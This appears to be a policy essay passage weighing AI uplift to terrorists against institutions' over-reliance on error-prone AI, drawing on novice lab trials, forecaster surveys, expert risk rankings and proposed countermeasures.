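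*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives several reasons to expect governments to be careful. Leaders don't want to lose control over whether a war escalates, armed forces test important systems strictly, and nobody wants a nuclear weapon that might go off by mistake. These incentives are real, but the Pentagon also wanted the option of using Claude in autonomous weapons that its own supplier considered unsafe. Caution about nuclear weapons may not extend to the conventional systems and intelligence reports that could start a nuclear crisis.

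According to the article, trust is also likely to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, until they learn from experience what it can do. Too little trust can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading rifles, which probably hurt their army's performance. An officer who ignored a good AI system might likewise miss its evidence that an alarm was false. Soldiers learned about rifles by firing them in many battles, but a nuclear early-warning crew may never face a real attack, and exercises can replace only some of that experience.

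Governments will also differ in how much risk they accept. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to hand decisions to a machine. The article suggests that countries with more vulnerable forces, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Pakistan has endorsed human control over nuclear use, but North Korea has made no such commitment.

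## What each view predicts and how to tell them apart

An AI that makes too many mistakes for an army to trust could still help a terrorist, depending on how long the terrorist's project is and whether he can try again after a failure.

### Do a system's errors protect against its misuse?

Suppose a project has twenty steps, a chatbot's advice is right 95% of the time at each step, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through all twenty steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Errors therefore give some protection against misuse, especially in longer projects. But this protection shrinks quickly as models improve. If the advice is right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing rises to about 82%.

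An attacker who fails may also be able to start again. Five independent attempts, each with a 36% chance of success, give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.64⁵). An army can't take back an air strike, and if it makes 1,000 decisions with a system that is right 99% of the time, about ten will be wrong. A model could therefore be useful to the attacker at 95% accuracy and still be unfit for the army at 99%.

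People who check the system's output can reduce the army's errors. If they catch nine of the ten mistakes, only one gets through. If they catch three, about the same share as the doctors caught of the faulty AI-drafted messages to patients, seven get through.

The attacker's 89% is a best case. It assumes that he notices every failure, survives it and doesn't repeat the same mistake.

| What happens when an attempt fails | Chance of success in up to five attempts |
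|---|---|
| The attacker always notices and can try again | 89% |
| Half the time he doesn't notice, or can't continue | 53% |
| He never notices, or can never continue | 36% |
| Every new attempt repeats the same mistake | 36% |

An attacker who misses or ignores a failure, as Aum Shinrikyo did, stops too early and uses a weapon that doesn't work. An attacker who could spot every wrong step and repeat it once would raise his chance of finishing the project in one attempt from 36% to 95%. Spotting only half of the wrong steps would raise it to 59%. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't recognise bad advice. If so, retries will help beginners less than they help experts.

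Some failures are also dangerous. A former Boko Haram commander told Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you," and added that AI "gives you accuracy". The interviews in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, though members told her they had used AI since 2023. If the commander is right, such a group benefits more from making fewer mistakes than from having the chance to try again.

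A model that sometimes fails at a task is more useful to someone who can check the results and try again. If it has a 60% chance of completing the task, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 94%. Inconsistency makes a model hard for an institution to use, but it is less of a problem for a patient attacker. Trying again doesn't help if the model always fails at the task, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

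An AI's errors should protect best against long projects in which results come slowly and failures are dangerous or hard to recognise. Making a biological weapon is more like this than writing software or planning a shooting. The chance of success in one attempt may also be far below 36%. If it were 1%, five attempts would give about a 5% chance of at least one success.

### The predictions compared

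Both views can be true, but they lead to different predictions. In the table, predictions marked "inferred" follow from a view's reasoning, and the other entries come from the people or organisations named.

| Question | Uplift view | Over-reliance view | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will new novice trials find? | Inferred: newer models will clearly raise success in the laboratory | No firm prediction. Inferred for those who also doubt uplift: little or no gain | No, if the person also doubts uplift |
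| What will the first mass-casualty event linked to AI be? | Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to let groups like Aum do far more damage | Marcus fears that AI mistakes could start a series of reprisals. Inferred: an institution acts on a false output | No |
| What if models become more reliable? | Inferred: misuse becomes more dangerous | Inferred: each decision becomes safer, but total harm depends on how much more people rely on AI | No |
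| What if more institutions use AI? | Inferred: little direct effect on misuse | Inferred: more harm from errors, unless testing and review improve too | No |
| What if open-weight models spread? | Hendrycks and colleagues expect misuse to become more likely | Narayanan and Kapoor expect less dependence on a few companies' models | No, but both could be right |
| Will AI help with conventional attacks? | Inferred: yes | Inferred: probably, though this is not its main concern | Yes |
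| Will a typical year pass without a CBRN attack that AI made possible? | Inferred: yes, for now | Inferred: yes | Yes |

People may cite the events in the last two rows as proof of their own view, but a run of better-planned bombings would fit either view, and so would another quiet year. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But Juelich warns that small gains can add up to new abilities, citing former members who told her AI had played an important part in learning to turn drones into weapons.

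The views differ most clearly on the effect of making AI more reliable. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% at each of twenty steps more than doubles an attacker's chance of completing them all in one attempt, while an army that makes the same number of decisions would make only a fifth as many errors. Better reliability may also attract more attackers, because terrorists prefer dependable technology.

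But institutions may respond to a better system by using it more and checking it less. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while the number of decisions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, total errors would double from ten to twenty. To test the over-reliance view, researchers would therefore need to count the decisions that AI influences as well as measure the error rate.

Wider use of AI by armies might also help non-state groups indirectly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that an increase in wars that are not between great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which it splits into the rate of attempts, their chance of success and their severity. One reason is that AI capabilities may pass from one fighting force to another. The paper stresses that the effect could be smaller or much larger than estimated, especially for biological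 attacks. If the paper is right, putting AI into more military systems could increase both dangers.

### What forecasters expected from the novice trial

Predictions about novice trials are the easiest of these to check, because researchers can ask for forecasts before anyone knows the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, did this for Active Site's trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

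| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most people expected both groups of novices to do better than they did, and AI to help much more than it did.

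The virologists' figures were furthest from the result, mainly because they thought novices would do well even without AI. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to Active Site's later estimate of 1.4 times for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success. However, the groups were so small that the differences between them were not statistically significant.

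The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for people who had been so wrong about the trial, but it may be reasonable if they expected most of the risk to come from accidents, trained scientists or newer models. Among the 15 people whose trial forecasts had been best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

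Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25% of the novices in the AI group succeeded in the laboratory and only 5% of those in the internet group did, a fivefold difference, the median estimate would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

The risk rises less than the skill partly because the estimate includes accidents, which novice uplift might hardly affect. If accidents and state programmes made up half of the 0.3%, and that half stayed the same, the rest would have to rise nearly fourfold, from 0.15% to 0.55%, for the total to reach 0.7%. The risk also depends on whether attackers want to cause an outbreak and can complete the other stages.

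Forecasters expect about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. These gains are much smaller than Amodei's warnings suggest. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected, so the same people may have overestimated how much AI helps in the laboratory now and underestimated how much it will help later.

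A repeat of the trial with the same number of people would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect that raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, but would probably miss a doubling. Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 7% from one of 11%. A second trial with no clear difference would therefore be strong evidence against a large uplift but only weak evidence against a modest one.

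### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Forecasts about attacks are harder to check than forecasts about trials. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which ends with nine "falsifiable predictions" about how the first major terrorist attack with AI help might occur, and with two invented scenarios. The predictions cover cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical attacks. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out which mistakes led to it. This one covers mistakes by AI developers, the companies that distribute models, and governments. Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper are among its authors.

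In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model (one that people can reach only through its developer) with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor conversations and users. Developers of open-weight models have fewer reliable options. Casper says people have already put about 15,000 modified models online that are not expected to refuse any harmful request.

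He thinks the risk of a major attack could become credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He is most confident about cyberattacks, because there is more open research on them and recent models have shown great skill. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks. He says that in an attack in India, people consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. This shows that people look to AI for such help, but not that the models made them more capable.

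Casper's expectation about the type of model would be wrong if attackers succeeded with a closed model whose safeguards experts had rated as strong beforehand. The rating has to come before the attack because if people call safeguards poor only because an attack got past them, no closed-model attack could count against the prediction. Casper's claim that "something's eventually going to happen" is even harder to disprove because it has no deadline.

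He makes a more precise forecast about open-weight models, which he says stay about six months behind the best closed ones. He expected one to match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026. If the same delay applies to biology, the results of a novice trial that takes a year to plan, run and analyse will usually come out after open-weight models have caught up with the model tested. According to an article in War on the Rocks, open-weight models also generally receive less scrutiny than those of the large developers.

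Under this definition, a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage without hurting anyone would also count as major, but it would not be evidence that AI helps people make pathogens. If an attacker had used a chatbot, investigators would still need to establish what he could have done without it, which would require records of his conversations, his earlier training and where he had been stuck.

The same question arises after a mistaken air strike, as it did after the one in Minab. Some events would fit both views, such as a terrorist attack made possible by a company's misplaced trust in a filter.

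### Which danger comes first and which is larger

The first mass-casualty event may come from the smaller danger. Suppose that AI errors in armies and hospitals cause one disaster a year that kills 100 people, and that AI-assisted attackers cause one epidemic every 200 years that kills a million. The chance that an AI error causes the first disaster is over 99%, but on average errors would kill 100 people a year and epidemics 5,000. Early disasters caused by errors therefore wouldn't refute the uplift view, though people who hold that view would be wrong to dismiss the errors because each is small.

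Expert surveys offer another way to compare the dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. This was the risk that most experts named among their top three. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity.

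This result doesn't clearly favor the uplift view, because the categories don't match the two views. The weapons category includes malware and autonomous weapons as well as CBRN weapons, so the 21% isn't an estimate of novice uplift. Parts of the over-reliance view appear under other headings. One of the five most severe risks was competition that leads developers to release "unsafe and error-prone systems", and another was false information that people base decisions on.

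The 21% is also much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. Saeri and colleagues covered far more kinds of attack and counted either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. They reported averages, while the institute reported medians. If nine people give a risk of 0.3% and one gives 20%, the median is 0.3% but the average is almost 2.3%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

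Two other publications point out opposite dangers in such forecasts. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, criticizes calculations that make speculative claims look precise, but accepts that non-state actors could use AI to do terrible damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes combining carefully developed disaster scenarios with numerical estimates. Such scenarios can reveal dangers that nobody had considered, but a vivid scenario isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

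### Results that should change people's minds

The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking what evidence would support or undermine a claimed risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change a policy. The most useful evidence on the uplift view would be a series of laboratory trials with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling. If those trials kept finding no gain while benchmark scores rose, supporters should be less confident that high scores lead to practical help. A large gain should worry sceptics even before any attack, because attacks are too rare to give early warning.

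To test the over-reliance view, armed forces and hospitals could extend the false-alarm exercises described earlier to other kinds of planted error. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, even when busy and after months of good advice from the AI, Khlaaf's argument that a human reviewer makes little practical difference would look much weaker. These exercises should also have a comparison group that works without AI.

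Neither set of tests can settle which problem is worse. Even if a trial showed that AI makes novices five times as capable, and an exercise showed that officers miss half of a system's errors, governments would still have to compare how often each problem causes harm and how many people it kills. They would have to do this without good evidence of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

### Policies for one danger or both

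The Federation of American Scientists uses a common national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Uplift mainly increases threat, because more people become able to attack, while over-reliance mainly increases vulnerability, because institutions let errors through. The table applies this distinction to some proposed measures, and its judgements about their effects are inferences.

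| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on answers about biological weapons | Reduces it for users of closed models | Little, unless people take the filter as proof that a model is safe |
| Limits on releasing dangerous open-weight models | Reduces it | May worsen it by making institutions depend on fewer models |
| Checks on DNA orders | Reduces it | None |
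| A safety case for each military or medical use | Little | Reduces it |
| Exercises with planted errors | Little | Reduces it |
| Independent testing and incident reports | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Better preparation for epidemics and other emergencies | Limits the harm | Limits some of the harm |

People who worry most about uplift favour the first three measures, while those who worry most about over-reliance favour safety cases and realistic exercises. Someone who doubts uplift can still support DNA checks. Preparation for epidemics would also help against natural diseases. Saeri's experts thought practical, cost-effective measures could cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, although they may not all have had the same measures in mind.

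Measures against misuse have drawbacks. Casper accepts that a model can't be both as useful as possible to scientists and as safe as possible, because the skills that help with legitimate virology also help with harmful work. Defence against terrorists can also create new forms of over-reliance on AI. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), an account of the CSIS study, reports that intelligence agencies already use machine learning to predict attacks and detect suspicious behaviour, and that this raises concerns about errors and civil liberties. An agency that trusted such a system too much might investigate innocent people and miss a real attacker.

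Measures that preserve time to check an alarm are useful in military crises, whether or not AI caused it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which considers both military escalation and chemical or biological misuse, recommends keeping opportunities to verify and deliberate before any irreversible action. In an epidemic, leaders could use that time to find out whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate before blaming another country.

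An example shows when a shared measure is better than a targeted one. Suppose that only one of the two dangers is real, that it would kill 1,000 people a year, and that nobody knows which one it is. A targeted measure against misuse would halve deaths from misuse, while a shared measure would cut deaths from either danger by 30%. If the two dangers are equally likely to be real, the targeted measure would save an average of 250 lives a year and the shared one 300. The targeted measure would save more lives only if the chance that misuse is the real danger were above 60%. If both dangers are real and each would kill 1,000 people a year, the shared measure would save 600 lives a year and the targeted one 500.

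Brobst warns in Breaking Defense that a major AI-assisted attack could lead governments to impose unpredictable and heavy-handed rules, such as compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. Deciding on a response beforehand would reduce that risk. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes funding commitments that take effect when a specified event happens or a trusted forecast reaches an agreed level. For example, a funder might promise to spend $100 million on defence if an AI-assisted cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage, or if forecasters put the chance of such an attack above 5%.

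Someone who thinks such an attack will never happen can still make the promise, because they don't expect to pay. A funder could use the same method for over-reliance by promising money for independent reviewers if planted errors got through too often in exercises. But people have a reason to distort forecasts that release money, and the article warns that they may be tempted to use forecasts as propaganda. A funder would need forecasters who gained nothing from the payment, and a definition of the event that both sides had accepted in advance.
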